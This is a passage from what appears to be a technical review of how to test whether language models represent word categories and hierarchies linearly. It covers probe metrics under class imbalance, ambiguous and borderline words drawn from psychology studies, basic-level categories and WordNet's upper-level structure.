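Accuracy is the least useful of these, because rejecting every word does slightly better than the probe. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so its expected value doesn't depend on the proportion of members. But even with an AUC close to 1, many non-members can score higher than members. In a category of 50 among 256,000 words, an AUC of 0.99 means that an average of about 2,560 non-members score higher than each member.

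AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. The linear theory predicts that all members of a category project equally, but the AUC would be 1 even if members projected anywhere from 0.3 to 3, as long as non-members stayed below 0.2. AUC can therefore support the weaker claim that one direction separates a category, but not the claim that its members project equally.

For hierarchies, the most serious problem is that a large number of easy non-members hides confusion between sibling categories. Suppose the 60,000 words include 300 animals that aren't mammals, and a probe trained to detect mammals detects animals instead, labeling every animal a mammal and rejecting all other words. Its accuracy is 99.5% and its AUC is 0.997, even though it can't distinguish a mammal from a bird. Calculated against the other animals alone, its AUC would be 0.5. Its precision of 67% is some warning, but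 precision would be higher if the vocabulary had fewer names for birds and fish. Researchers should therefore report false acceptances separately for siblings and for unrelated words.

Precision doesn't account for members that the probe misses, and it can't be compared directly between categories of different sizes. A precision of 49% is 49 times chance when members make up 1% of the words, but a precision of 60% is only 1.2 times chance when they make up half.

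Averaging accuracy over a whole hierarchy also requires choosing how to weight the categories. Suppose a probe recognises 95% of the words in one category of 5,000 and 55% of the words in each of 20 categories of 50. The average over words is 88%, which hides the failure on almost every category. The average over categories is 57%, which gives a noisy result from 15 test words as much influence as a precise one from 1,500. Averaging over levels, as Sakata and colleagues did, changes the weights again. With nested categories, even the average over words weights words unequally, because "dog" counts once for each ancestor in the test. Reporting both averages, along with a plot of accuracy against category size, would show whether size explains the difference.

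### How imbalance moves the cut-off and the direction

A probe that minimises the total number of errors becomes stricter when members are rare. If members' projections are normally distributed around 1 and non-members' around 0, both with standard deviation σ, the best cut-off is

½ + σ² ln(non-members / members).

With equal numbers, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. With σ = 0.25 and 600 members among 60,000 words, it rises to 0.79:

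| Cut-off | Members accepted | Non-members accepted | Total errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 1,365 | 30% |
| 0.79 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 167 | 91% |

For 50 members among 256,000, the best cut-off is 1.03, which rejects more than half of the members. A researcher who looked only at the percentage of members accepted might conclude that the model represents small categories poorly, even though every category in this example has the same geometry.

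In this simple model, imbalance changes the cut-off but not the direction. Imbalance changes the direction too if members and non-members vary in different ways. For example, in two dimensions, the group means might differ by (1, 1), with variances along the two axes of 4 and 1 for members and 1 and 4 for non-members. Ordinary two-group discriminant analysis divides the difference between the means by the pooled variance. With equal groups, the pooled variances are both 2.5, so the fitted direction is at 45 degrees to the first axis. With 99 non-members for each member, they are 1.03 and 3.97, and the direction turns to about 15 degrees. An angle test using directions fitted this way would partly measure category size. Park and colleagues' variant avoids this effect because it uses only the category's own words, after a whitening step that is the same for every category.

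The children of a single parent can still be imbalanced. Suppose the average mammal vector is (2, 2, 0) and the average bird vector is (2, 0, 2). The direction (2, 0, 0) represents "animal" perfectly, because mammals and birds project equally onto it. If the animal category contains equal numbers of both, its average is (2, 1, 1). Mammals and birds also project equally onto this vector, and the mammal average minus the animal average is perpendicular to it.

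If 90% of the animal words name mammals, however, the mean is (2, 1.8, 0.2). The scaled projection is then 1.04 for mammals and 0.60 for birds, as if birds were less animal than mammals. The cosine in the parent-child orthogonality test is 0.42 for mammals and −0.42 for birds instead of 0. Discriminant analysis reduces the unwanted contrast between mammals and birds, by about 40% if the words within each child category have a variance of 1 in every direction.

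Noise also affects the larger child's test more. Mammal minus animal is a ninth as long as bird minus animal, so an estimation error of the same size changes its direction much more. If a child contains all of its parent's words, the difference is zero. Park and colleagues merged any parent that had a single child with that child. This removes the clearest cases, but not those in which one of several children contains nearly all of the parent's words.

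### Probes on scarce and unbalanced data

A better set of coordinates might reduce the number of examples a probe needs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's hidden state as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Many latents seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe that uses only the most relevant ones should be less likely to fit noise.

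The study used 113 yes-or-no data sets, several of which are essentially membership tests, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. The main experiments used the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2B. In the scarcity experiment, the number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024. In the imbalance experiment, the proportion of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95% and was the same in the training and test sets.

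To imitate the choice a researcher would face, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the probe with the best validation AUC for each data set and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with five conventional methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and once with autoencoder probes added. The additional probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting in either experiment, even though the procedure selected them for up to 40 data sets in each.

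This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders, at least those available at the time, don't make up for a shortage of examples. It doesn't show that imbalance is harmless, because the experiment compared two sets of methods under the same conditions. AUC also doesn't reflect the loss of precision. Even the most unbalanced setting, at 5%, was mild compared with a vocabulary, where a category of 50 words among 256,000 tokens is 0.02% of the total.

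One of their examples shows that a high score on held-out data can also be misleading. A single latent identified prompts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The latent responded mainly to the English phrase, which ordinary held-out prompts couldn't reveal because they were also in English. Holding out whole branches, as Sakata and colleagues did, makes the test words differ more from the words used to fit the vector. For example, a researcher could fit the mammal vector on land mammals and test it on whales and seals, although a category of 50 words may not have enough branches for this.

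### Subsampling, reweighting and balanced subtrees

The simplest remedy for imbalance is to fit the probe on all the members and an equally large random sample of non-members. This moves the cut-off back to the middle, but it makes the training words even easier to separate. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, there are fewer points than dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any labelling. In a sample of 4,096 words, twice the number of dimensions, a typical random subset of up to about 1,143 words still forms a face by Donoho and Tanner's figures, compared with 212 in the full vocabulary.

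Random subsampling also removes most of the siblings. If 300 of the 59,400 non-members are other animals, a sample of 600 will contain about three. The researcher can add siblings and match the remaining non-members to the members in frequency and capitalisation, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting those properties.

A balanced test set can't measure a low rate of false acceptance accurately. With 600 non-members and a true rate of 1%, the expected number of false acceptances is 6, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The observed rate could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%, which correspond to precisions of about 62% and 41% in the full vocabulary. It is better to subsample only the training data and test on all the remaining words.

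Reweighting keeps every non-member and counts each member more heavily, for example 99 times when members make up 1% of the words. This also moves the cut-off back towards the middle. But the estimate of what 600 members have in common becomes no more precise, because it still rests on 600 words. A word wrongly listed as a member also distorts the fit as much as 99 words wrongly listed as non-members. And when a hyperplane already separates the training words, there are no errors for the weights to penalise, so reweighting may change little in the small categories it is meant to help.

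Weights are more useful inside a parent category. In the example with 90% mammals, averaging the mammal mean and the bird mean equally gives (2, 1, 1) and restores the right angle. But each bird word then has nine times the influence of a mammal word, so a small or badly chosen list of birds can distort the parent's vector.

A researcher can also choose parts of the hierarchy in which siblings already have similar sizes. This avoids artificial weights and makes scores easier to compare, but it makes the results less representative. Natural taxonomies are skewed, and the skew depends on what one counts. Most known animal species are insects, but a vocabulary of common English words may well have more names for mammals than for insects. A study restricted to balanced branches would provide little evidence about categories with one dominant child, where the estimated parent vector is most likely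 to be inaccurate.

Balance also makes the parent-child orthogonality test easier to pass for the wrong reason, as the invented parent of tools, fruits and planets showed. Balanced subtrees are good for comparing membership scores, but an orthogonality test on them needs the control with shuffled parents. Running the same test on a skewed subtree, first weighting words equally and then weighting children equally, would show how much of the measured angle depends on category size.

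## Clear and ambiguous membership

Even a large, balanced category is a poor test if its labels are doubtful. Some words have several senses, such as "bat" (an animal or a piece of sports equipment) and "crane" (a bird or a machine). Some members are borderline or atypical, such as the tomato among fruits. Some categories overlap, so a stove can be both furniture and an appliance, although many tests accept only one answer. These problems can all make a category look non-linear when it isn't, but they need different remedies. For example, sentence context can show which sense of "bat" is meant, but it does little to settle whether a tomato is a fruit.

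### One vector for several senses

A model has one unembedding vector for the token "bat", and that vector has to reflect both the animal and the sports bat. For word statistics, the effect of this ambiguity can be calculated with Nava and Wyart's measure of association, M, which depends on how many times more often two words occur together than chance predicts. For an ambiguous word, this ratio is the average of the ratios for its senses, weighted by each sense's share of the word's uses. Suppose the animal occurs near "cave" three times as often as chance predicts and the sports bat exactly as often as chance predicts. If each sense accounts for half of the uses, the ratio for "bat" is 2 and M is 0.67, compared with 1 for the animal alone. If the animal accounts for only 10% of the uses, the ratio is 1.2 and M is 0.18.

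Park and colleagues' theory doesn't exactly fit an ambiguous word like "bat". Suppose a researcher adds a vector that multiplies the odds of every animal against every non-animal by 10. In a context where half the probability of "bat" comes from the animal, the odds of "bat" against "table" should grow by a factor of (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5. Where 90% comes from the animal, the factor should be 9.1. But adding a vector changes a token's score by the same amount in every context, so the best possible fit is a compromise, with a projection somewhere between 0 and 1. This happens because each token has only one vector, and it isn't evidence against a linear representation of animals.

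Researchers often make the problem worse by counting a word under all its senses. A word list that includes everything below a WordNet synset puts "crane" among both the birds and the machines. Suppose 20% of the words listed under a category are mostly used in other senses and have no component along the category's direction. If the category's vector is the mean of the listed words, it is only 80% as long as it should be. The real members have a scaled projection of 0.8/0.64, or 1.25, and the other 20% have 0. The average over held-out words is still 1, because they include the same share of words that don't belong, so a researcher who reports only the average will miss the problem. It does show up in the standard deviation, which is 0.5 in this example.

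In a distance test, listing "crane" in both the bird and machine branches causes the same error as duplicating "dog", because the two copies share one vector. Merging the copies into one node creates a shortcut that puts their parent categories two steps apart. The merged node has two parents, as in multiple inheritance, but no crane is both a bird and a machine, whereas a dog can be both a mammal and a pet.

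### Filtering out ambiguous words

Nava and Wyart tried to avoid these problems by matching each synset with a single word. For every word and synset, they computed

share = recorded uses of the word in that synset / recorded uses of the word in all its synsets.

The counts come from WordNet and cover all parts of speech, which is right because a token has the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb. If WordNet recorded ten uses of "bat", six for the animal, three for the club and one for the verb, the shares would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For each synset, Nava and Wyart kept the word with the highest share, broke ties by how common the words are in English, and dropped the synset if a tie remained. In the synset that contains both "automobile" and "machine", "machine" should have the lower share, because most of its uses belong to other synsets. The procedure reduced 17,566 nouns to 11,735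 word-sense pairs.

That is a loss of a third, but not all the missing words were ambiguous, since a clear word is also dropped if a synonym ranks higher. Some of the remaining words are still ambiguous. The paper mentions no minimum share, so a word with a share of 0.4 can represent a synset if no other candidate ranks higher. A word with no recorded uses gets a share of zero, and when no candidate has any recorded uses, frequency determines the choice.

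Counting senses is a cruder alternative. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) counted the WordNet senses of items from classic psychology experiments. Most had one or two, but "running" had 52 and "saw" had 28, mainly because "saw" is also the past tense of "see". They concluded that ambiguity couldn't explain their results. The counts alone don't establish this, because they don't measure how often each sense is used. A word with two equally common senses can be more ambiguous in practice than a word with ten senses that is almost always used in the same one. Rerunning the analysis without the ambiguous words would be more convincing.

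Excluding ambiguous words also changes the sample. Common words tend to have more senses than rare ones, so a strict filter removes much of the everyday vocabulary and leaves technical terms. It can also remove the name of a general category, such as "plant", which can mean a factory. Excluding these words leaves open how models handle ambiguity, which Nava and Wyart list among the limitations of their work.

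It is better to leave ambiguous words out of the fit and keep them for testing. A researcher could estimate the bird and machine vectors from unambiguous words and project "crane" onto both. If the token's vector mixes its senses, both projections should lie between 0 and 1. Across many such words, a word's projection onto a category should then rise with the share of its uses that belong to that category.

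### Words in sentences

Hidden states can also separate a word's senses if the sentence contains a clue, because the model computes a new one for every sentence. Shani and colleagues mostly used "This is a {word}.", which they chose because it adds little meaning, and "This is a bat." fits both senses equally well. The hidden states matched human categories better than the models' fixed input vectors did. Average agreement rose from about 0.45 to about 0.55 at the best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the sentence is so neutral, little of that gain is likely to come from separating senses.

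The clue also has to come before the word. Models such as Llama and Gemma process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "bat" contains no information from the words that follow it. That hidden state can therefore reflect the mention of a cave in "Out of the cave flew a bat" but not in "The bat flew out of the cave".

Using a sentence to disambiguate a word creates a new risk: the hidden state may encode "animal" because of the rest of the sentence rather than the word itself. Putting non-members in the same slot can reveal this. If "rocket" in "Out of the cave flew a rocket" also has a high projection on the animal vector, the test is partly measuring the context. Sentences don't help when the test uses unembedding vectors, which are the same in every context.

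### Borderline members

The classic evidence on borderline cases comes from McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*. Thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, such as apple to fruit, and repeated the task a few weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was, on a scale up to 10. The first group agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers when judging whether highly typical items like chair, or unrelated ones like cucumber, were furniture. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed and often changed their answers. One item in the kitchen utensil list had a typicality of 8.04, yet only 47% of responses counted it as a kitchen utensil.

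The reversals rule out the explanation that each person has a sharp boundary and people differ only in where it lies. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, describes similar results from another study, in which people narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly excluded sponges, with no obvious break between members and non-members.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items in 17 categories. An item's typicality had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of people who accepted it as a category member, after he corrected for differences between the lists. Among the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted, the correlation was still 0.85, but it varied by category. It was 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish, where items of nearly equal typicality had acceptance rates from 20% to 90%.

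People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. They apparently rely more on appearance when rating typicality and more on biological knowledge when deciding membership. But that knowledge is patchy. When Hampton let 20 students answer "only technically a member" or "technically not a member", sharks, stingrays and seahorses received both answers, although all three are fish. WordNet's animal branches largely follow biology, so a test based on them may judge a model by classifications that many of the people who wrote its training text didn't know.

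Sakata and colleagues' method put the dolphin under Cetacea and then Cetacea under fish. This mistake resembles the way people judge whales fairly typical of fish while denying that they are fish, especially as the researchers kept only facts that the model had answered correctly in a quiz. But one error is weak evidence. The same method put Leping, a Chinese city, in India, even though a city's country is not ambiguous. The dolphin error could also come from an imprecise map, since each map is based on only eight examples. If similarity to fish is the cause, the method should misplace whales and seals more often than land mammals, and fish should be the usual wrong answer.

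### Car seats and furniture

Borderline cases can also break nesting. In experiments that Hampton published in 1982, people agreed that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture. These judgments can't all hold if the concepts are sets, because every car seat would then be furniture, but they arise naturally if membership depends on similarity. Suppose one thing counts as a kind of another if the angle between their vectors is below 45 degrees. If car seat is 40 degrees from chair, and chair is 40 degrees from furniture in the same direction, then car seat is 80 degrees from furniture and does not count as furniture.

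Sloman argued in 1998 that people's inferences about categories don't follow a tree either. In a tree, whatever is true of all birds is true of every kind of bird. But people extend a property more confidently to typical kinds than to atypical ones, even when they accept that both belong to the category. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, cites both lines of work as evidence that such judgments can consistently conflict with logic.

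The effect on a linear test depends on where the labels come from. If people label each link separately, the category of chairs may contain words that the category of furniture doesn't. Park and colleagues' derivation of parent-child orthogonality assumes that this never happens. If the researcher instead collects every word below a WordNet synset, the lists are nested by construction, but they may count "car seat" as furniture when most people wouldn't. A model that matched people's judgments would then score worse than one that followed WordNet. The safest choice is a branch in which people accept the links to more distant ancestors as well as those to parents, which a researcher can check by asking about grandparents directly.

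### Categories that overlap

Sometimes an item's membership in a category is clear, but it is wrong to assume that the item has only one category. WordNet records some of these overlaps as second parents, but many hierarchies leave them out. McCloskey and Glucksberg had ten more judges look for categories that overlapped with an item instead of containing it, and dropped 48 of the 540 items as a result. The list of carpenter's tools shrank to ten items, Hampton suggests, because people in other trades use most of the same tools.

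Overlap also affects the labels that people give. Hampton found that people were less likely to accept an object as a member of one artifact category if it was a better example of another. For instance, people accepted stoves, refrigerators and sewing machines as furniture less often than the objects' typicality predicted, perhaps because they thought of them as appliances. He found no such effect for biological categories, which rarely overlap except when one contains the other.

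Listing a stove only as an appliance lowers the score of a model that correctly represents it as furniture too, just as cutting dog's link to pet does. A test that picks the best of several siblings has the same problem. Sakata and colleagues' method labelled the New York Times Company a consumer goods company when the recorded answer was "media company", and this scored no better than "airline" would have. Overlap also undermines the simplex prediction, because Park and colleagues prove it only for mutually exclusive siblings.

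The remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so that a word can belong to several. If a test needs sibling categories that do not overlap, animals are a better choice than household objects.

### Equal projection and typicality

Park and colleagues' theory predicts that "robin" and "penguin" have equal projections on the bird vector. This doesn't clearly conflict with the psychological finding that robins are more typical birds than penguins, because typicality is different from degree of membership. A difference in degree of membership would clearly conflict with the theory.

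Hampton explains how the two are related with a threshold model. Both depend on how similar an item is to the category's prototype, but typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays near zero, climbs through a borderline region and levels off at one. Robins and penguins are both past the borderline region, so both are fully birds even though robins are more typical. The equation he fitted to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data in 1998 gives a sense of scale:

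| Corrected typicality | Predicted share of people who say yes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 9 | 99% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

One extra point of typicality adds 22 percentage points in the middle of the scale and only about one at the top. If projections reflect membership, then, they should be equal for all clear members and intermediate only for disputed ones. If they reflect typicality, they should differ among the clear members too. For the fruit vector, the possibilities are:

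| Word | Sharp membership | Graded membership | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 1 | highest |
| fig | 1 | 1 | lower |
| tomato | 0 or 1 | about 0.5 | lower still |
| carrot | 0 | 0 | lowest |

The theory fits the first column exactly and the second for all clear cases. Only the last column contradicts it outright. A model's output can't show whether its projections are equal, because a model with equal projections may still produce "robin" far more often than "penguin" after "A typical bird is the". The theory describes how adding the bird vector changes the odds, and is consistent with the odds being uneven beforehand.

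Shani and colleagues tested typicality in more than 40 models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg and from Eleanor Rosch. They measured the cosine between each item's vector and its category name's vector (for example, "robin" and "bird") and compared it with human typicality ratings. With the fixed input vectors, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The correlation was weaker still at the layers whose clusters best matched the human categories.

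A correlation near zero isn't good evidence for equal projection, even though equal projection predicts it. The vector of the word "bird" represents one word, with its own frequency and grammar, and may be quite different from a direction fitted to the names of many birds. A poor measure of membership would also produce a weak correlation. For the same reason, Shani and colleagues' interpretation of the result as a failure to capture human nuance is premature. A direct test would fit the bird vector on some birds and check whether the projections of the others follow their typicality. It should compare words of similar frequency, because Hampton found that people give unfamiliar items lower typicality ratings, and a model's vectors for rare words may be less accurate.

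### Vague category or failed test

An intermediate projection for "tomato" is therefore ambiguous. It could reflect a vague category, or it could mean that no direction represents fruit. The other words in the category usually provide the answer:

| Cause | Words with unexpected projections | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several senses | Ambiguous words | A clue earlier in the sentence moves the projection towards 0 or 1 |
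| Vague boundary | Words that people disagree about | Projections rise with the share of people who say yes |
| Overlapping categories | Words that fit two siblings | Separate yes-or-no labels remove the errors |
| No linear representation | Clear, undisputed words as well | A non-linear classifier succeeds on held-out words where a linear one fails |

Context helps separate ambiguity from vagueness. Hampton reports that when he and Dubois gave people an elaborate scenario for each borderline item, the participants disagreed with one another and contradicted themselves just as much as without one. So although a sentence can make "bat" clearly an animal, context should not settle the category of "tomato" unless it changes the question, for example from cooking to botany.

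The model's answers are another check. If it classifies a tomato as a fruit in about half of a varied set of prompts, a projection of 0.5 matches its behaviour. If it does so in every prompt, the ambiguity is in the human labels, and a projection of 0.5 means the linear test has failed to recover a distinction that the model makes.

Disagreement also limits the score that any method can reach. If people split evenly over 10 of a category's 50 words, even the best possible classifier will match one person's labels on an average of only 45 words. An average accuracy of 90% is then the maximum, so comparing it with 98% on a category with clear members would be misleading.

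### Clean labels or graded ones

The simplest way to deal with vagueness is to remove the disputed words, but this can discard most of the list. Keeping only the items in Hampton's analysis with more than 95% or less than 5% acceptance would leave 158 of the 482. About 120 of these are members, or seven per category. McCloskey and Glucksberg chose items from the whole range of typicality, so an ordinary word list should lose a smaller share.

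Filtering out only the words that people disagree about keeps "penguin" among the birds, but filtering out untypical words removes it. Like second parents, untypical but undisputed members are valuable in a membership test because a model that only grouped similar words would probably fail on them.

The alternative is to keep the disputed words and use human agreement as a graded label. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) is the obvious resource. More than 600 native English speakers answered the question "Is X a type of Y?" for 2,616 word pairs on a scale from 0 to 10, and each pair received at least ten ratings.

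| Pair | Rating |
|---|---|
| chemistry / science | 10.0 |
| motorcycle / vehicle | 9.85 |
| gate / door | 6.53 |
| thesis / statement | 6.17 |
| shore / beach | 3.33 |
| vehicle / motorcycle | 1.09 |

Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.85, so people can agree fairly well on the degree of membership even where they would split on a yes-or-no question. The many clear pairs help raise that correlation, though. Membership ratings also differ from similarity ratings. Mouse and rat score 7.78 out of 10 for similarity in another dataset but only 2.22 here, because a mouse isn't a type of rat. A symmetric measure, such as the cosine between two word vectors, gives motorcycle/vehicle and vehicle/motorcycle the same score, so it can't reproduce the difference in their ratings.

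These ratings are the wrong target for testing equal projection, however. Vulić and colleagues deliberately combined typicality and membership in one question, so an untypical bird can get a lower rating while being just as much a bird. Using the ratings as labels would assume the graded pattern that the test is meant to detect. The instructions also told raters to say yes if any sense of a word fitted, so the label for "bat" as a mammal reflects the animal sense, while the model's vector reflects all the word's senses.

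The share of people who answer yes to a plain membership question is a better label, because it is close to 1 for both robins and penguins. It needs a fair number of judges, since for a true share of 50% the estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten judges and still 9 with 30. Clean and graded labels also work well together. The researcher fits the category's vector on undisputed words only, holding some out to test whether the direction exists. The researcher then projects the disputed words onto that vector and compares the results with the share of people who accept each word, which tests whether the model's boundary is vague in the same places as the human one.

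## Basic-level and very abstract categories

A poodle is a dog, a mammal and an animal, but most people who see one call it a dog. Psychologists call this middle level the basic level. The members of a basic-level category resemble one another and differ from the members of neighbouring categories, so a linear test on them is easy to pass. At the top of a hierarchy, in categories such as "entity" or "abstraction", the members have so little in common that a failed test is hard to interpret.

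### The evidence for a basic level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues built nine taxonomies with three levels each, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of the categories, with 20 students per category. They kept the attributes that at least six of the 20 had listed, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the average number of remaining attributes per category at each level for four of the taxonomies.

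| Taxonomy | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

The judges accepted no attributes for furniture as a whole, but an average of seven for chairs, tables and lamps. The few attributes at the top level were mostly functions, such as keeping the wearer warm. Parts and visible properties, such as a seat and legs, appeared at the middle level, and the bottom level added few attributes except for vehicles. Birds were an exception because they already shared 14 attributes at the top level, so for these city-dwelling students the basic level was "bird" and not "sparrow". Fish and trees were exceptions of the same kind.

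The basic level also stood out on other measures. Another 200 students described the movements they make when using each object, and their descriptions shared one movement for furniture but about 12 for chairs, tables and lamps. Rosch and colleagues also laid outline drawings of objects over one another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects with the same basic-level name overlapped more than objects that shared only a top-level category. Students who heard a name and then saw a matching picture confirmed the match in 535 milliseconds for names like "chair", 591 for "furniture" and 659 for "kitchen chair". Students asked to name pictures gave the basic-level name 1,595 times out of 1,618.

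These results are strong, but they cover only the part of the vocabulary that fits neatly into a taxonomy. Rosch and colleagues used only items that five judges had all placed under the same single parent, and they left out "food" because it cuts across other taxonomies. They also limited their claims to concrete objects. A category like "motivation" may have no basic level.

### Measuring how well a category holds together

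Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level with cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute, summed over the category's attributes. As a plain probability this would always favour the larger category, since anything that is a chair is also furniture. They acknowledge this in a footnote and say that their sum isn't a true probability. Category utility, a later measure, solves the problem more cleanly. For a category c and attributes f, it is

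P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²].

P(f | c)² is the chance of correctly guessing that a member has attribute f, if one guesses this as often as members have it. The sum is therefore the number of extra attributes one can guess correctly from knowing the category. Multiplying by P(c) penalises categories so narrow that they rarely apply.

Suppose there are eight equally common objects, half of them furniture and half vehicles. Furniture divides into chairs and tables, chairs divide into kitchen chairs and living-room chairs, and the other categories divide in the same way. Each top-level category has two attributes of its own, each middle-level category adds seven, and each bottom-level category adds two. These numbers are rounded from Rosch and colleagues' averages for their six non-biological taxonomies. When the category is unknown, the sum of P(f)² over all attributes is 3.

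| Category | Share of all objects | Sum of squares within the category | Gain over 3 | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1/2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chair | 1/4 | 10 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Kitchen chair | 1/8 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

"Chair" scores highest because it is almost as informative as "kitchen chair" and applies twice as often. This result depends on the middle level adding seven attributes. If it added only two, "furniture" would score slightly higher than "chair" (0.88 against 0.81).

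The example also shows how category level affects a linear test. If each attribute is a unit vector orthogonal to the others, and each object's vector is the sum of its attributes, then the squared distance between the centres of chairs and tables is 16, and each chair's squared distance from the chair centre is 1. For furniture and vehicles, the corresponding figures are 12 and 5. Furniture is therefore more spread out than chairs, and the furniture and vehicle centres are closer together than the chair and table centres.

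Yet both concepts are perfectly linear in this model, since the two furniture attributes define a direction on which all furniture projects equally and all vehicles project to zero. A researcher who estimates the category's vector with a simple mean won't find that direction exactly. The mean for furniture has a squared length of 6, of which only 2 comes from the attributes that all furniture shares. A lamp, held out of the fit, would have a scaled projection of 2/6, or 0.33. A new kind of chair would project at 9/10 on the chair vector. The gap between 0.33 and 0.9 comes entirely from how much the members have in common, so it would be a mistake to read it as a difference in linearity. (Discriminant analysis would narrow the gap.)

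### Why basic-level tests are easy to pass

A model that only grouped similar things would put chairs together and keep them apart from tables, so a successful membership test on chairs adds little to what a similarity score would show. Furniture is a better test because its members look different and people use them differently. If a vector fitted to chairs and tables also picks out lamps and beds, overall similarity is a less likely explanation.

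The test can be even easier because the names of many specific categories contain the basic-level name, as "kitchen chair" contains "chair". Sakata and colleagues represent a child by the hidden state at the last token of its name. For "kitchen chair" that would be the state at "chair", so a map to the parent "chair" could succeed by copying the word. Children such as "stool" and "recliner" would be better choices because their names don't contain the parent's name.

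Word frequency is a more complicated problem because it doesn't always favour the basic level. Basic-level words are often common, and a vocabulary contains many rare words and word fragments, so a vector fitted to familiar nouns may partly separate common tokens from rare ones. But among 15 pairs for which Rosch and colleagues had counts, the top-level name was more frequent than the basic-level one in nine, even though students almost never used it to name a picture. Frequency therefore needs to be checked in each hierarchy.

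Tests on unembedding vectors need many one-word members per category, and most basic-level categories of household objects don't have them. English has few single words for kinds of shirt or hammer. In such a test, "shirt" is usually a member of clothing and hardly ever a category with members of its own, so a test of everyday concepts is actually a test of the level above. Birds, fish and trees are exceptions. They behave as basic-level categories for many people, and English has plenty of one-word names for their members, such as "robin", "trout" and "oak". This makes them the best categories for testing the basic level without using hidden states.

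### What a failure at the top can mean

WordNet places every noun under "entity", so a membership test for "entity" has to take its non-members from other parts of speech. A model could then pass by separating nouns from verbs and adjectives, without representing the concept of an entity. One level down, some nouns do fall outside "abstraction", but a model could separate many of them from its members by how concrete they are, or by endings such as "-ness" and "-tion".

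Failures are just as ambiguous. The formula that Nava and Wyart fitted to word statistics gives an idea of how weak the shared part of an abstract category can be. Take word vectors whose dot products follow the formula, and suppose that all the words in a category are the same number of steps apart. If the category's vector is the mean of its training words, the number of words needed for held-out members to reach a projection of even 0.5 rises steeply:

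| Steps between members | Training words needed |
|---|---|
| 2 (siblings) | 11 |
| 4 | 139 |
| 6 | about 1,650 |

Real categories mix near and distant pairs, so this is only a rough guide. Abstract categories usually contain many words, which is why they can pass the test at all. But a small sample of words from "abstraction" could fail even if the model represents the category linearly, because the sample's mean would be mostly noise.

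A vector for the top category may measure a word's depth in the hierarchy rather than its membership in the category. Nava and Wyart's theory predicts that the largest principal component of a regular tree has the same sign for every word and varies only with depth. In their seven-word organism tree, if the category's vector is the mean of all seven words, the scaled projection is 1.13 for "organism", 1.18 for "plant" and "animal", and 0.88 for each of the four specific words. All seven are equally organisms, so the theory of linear representation predicts a projection of 1 for each. A researcher who fits a vector for a very general category should check whether the projections follow depth before drawing conclusions about membership.

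Very specific categories make poor tests for different reasons. They have few members, most with multi-token names, so they rarely reach the 50 words that Park and colleagues require. Even in a test on hidden states, the model may not have learned the facts about them.

### Roles and kinds in WordNet's upper levels

Even a perfect test needs a sensible hierarchy to compare against, and WordNet's upper levels are its weakest part. Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues (2003) examined these levels in *Sweetening WordNet with DOLCE* using formal ontology, the study of what sorts of things exist and how they relate. One of their main complaints is that WordNet mixes kinds with roles. Something belongs to a kind for as long as it exists, but plays a role only in certain circumstances. A rabbit, for example, is always an organism but is prey only when it is hunted.

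WordNet puts "person" under both "organism" and "causal agent". "Person" and "organism" are kinds, but "causal agent" is a role, so the second link makes a role the parent of a kind. This implies that nobody could be a person without causing something. Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues found a similar mixture among the children of "animal", where kinds such as "chordate" appear beside roles such as "work animal", "mate" and "prey".

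Treating "prey" and "chordate" as siblings under "animal" causes problems for several linear tests. A rabbit is a chordate and can also be prey, so the two categories overlap and the simplex prediction doesn't apply to them. Almost any animal can be prey, so a list of prey words is arbitrary, and a model that gave those words no common direction would be right. In a distance test, "prey" and "chordate" are equally far from "animal", although one describes a relationship between animals and the other describes anatomy.

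Some of the top-level groupings in WordNet 3.0 are odd. It defines a psychological feature as a feature of the mental life of a living organism, but lists "event" as one of its children, so a football match counts as a psychological feature. It also lists "group" under "abstraction". A test based on this hierarchy would penalise a model for placing football matches far from beliefs and motives, even though that distinction is reasonable.

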